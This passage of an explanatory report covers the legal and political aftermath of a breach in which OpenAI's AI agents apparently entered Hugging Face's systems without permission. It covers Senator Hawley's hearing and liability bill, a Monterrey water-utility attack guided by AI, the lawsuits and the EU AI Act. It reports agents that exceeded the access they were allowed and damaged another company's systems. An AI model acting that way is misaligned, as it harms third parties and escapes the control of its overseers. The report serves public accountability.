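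The hearing also addressed Hawley's worry about infrastructure. Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, a company that protects industrial control systems, described an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An AI system steered the attacker towards the network that controls the utility's equipment and quickly tried thousands of password combinations, but the attempt failed because the utility had replaced its default passwords. The attack shows that Hawley's concern was realistic, although it was directed by a person rather than an escaped agent. Gaudette added that many smaller American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks properly.

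### Hawley's liability bill

The day before the hearing, Hawley announced that he would introduce a bill on liability for damage caused by AI agents. Developers would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment, Roll Call reported. The bill would also clarify that the criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies and to people who use an agent to commit crimes.

Hawley told the hearing, "If you break it, you pay for it." Taken literally, that rule would require OpenAI to compensate Hugging Face simply because its agents did the damage. His bill, as he described it, is narrower because it would require recklessness. Hugging Face would therefore have to prove what OpenAI had known, which would give OpenAI a reason to keep its internal records out of view.

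Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged the senators to consider strict liability instead. According to Liu, he proposed it for cases where agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. The proposal would not have covered the Hugging Face breach, which caused none of these. Ohm thought existing negligence, product-liability and consumer-protection law might apply to OpenAI, but he expected "a lot of confusing case law" if Congress did not act. He also warned that hacking laws often require proof of intent, which legislators had defined with human offenders in mind.

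Hawley faced opposition from his own party. On September 29, while he was announcing his bill, Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson met AI executives at the White House, where the executives signed safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding". Reuters reported on December 3 that OpenAI and five other companies had agreed under those commitments to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Good audits could reveal weak controls before the next breach. But Hawley was asking about decisions OpenAI's staff had made in May, June and July, and the voluntary commitments give his subcommittee no right to see the auditors' findings.

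### After October 1

OpenAI's public silence is hard to interpret. Senate subcommittee staff and a company's lawyers often agree to a rolling production, in which the company hands over documents in batches for months after the original deadline, and neither side has to announce the agreement. OpenAI could also have sent Hawley a short letter referring him to the August report, or sent nothing. On the eve of the deadline, the spokesperson promised to keep working "constructively and proactively" with Hawley, but was referring to legislation rather than the documents.

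The public learned what OpenAI had told Casar largely because he and his office talked about it and published his response. An answer to Hawley might have become public in the same way. Hawley publicised his letter, his hearing and his bill, and he would have had good reason to publicise a striking answer or an open refusal as well. A partial answer under discussion would better explain his silence, but this is a guess.

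CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026) reported a demand that OpenAI, unlike with Hawley's questions, was legally required to meet. The state later alleged in its lawsuit that the company had supplied mostly public material. If that is true, Hawley is unlikely to have got much more with a voluntary request, although OpenAI may have seen more to gain from pleasing a senator than from pleasing a state that was preparing to sue it.

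Private litigants could also obtain records. On September 29 Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in a California court, alleging that the breach violated the state's computer-access law. Liu reported that the group wants an order forbidding OpenAI and its agents to enter other people's systems without permission, and is not asking for money. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". If the case survives OpenAI's first attempts to have it dismissed, each side can require the other to produce relevant documents through discovery, and a judge can enforce those demands without a Senate vote.

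The European Commission, the EU's executive, has more direct powers than Hawley. Under the EU's AI Act, it can require the developer of a general-purpose model to supply documents and information by a set date. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing or for giving incomplete or misleading answers. An incomplete answer that OpenAI could lawfully have given Hawley might therefore lead to a fine in Europe. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. On December 4, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

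The AI Act's exemption for research is a weakness in the Commission's case. Some lawyers argue that it covers testing inside a company, and most of the agents involved ran on a model that OpenAI never released. The Commission may have a stronger case over GPT-5.6 Sol, which went on general release just as the attack began. The Next Web noted in September that Europe was relying on "a legal duty and a small office". The office's staff would have to know which records to ask for, and OpenAI has still not identified the people who handled the early warnings.
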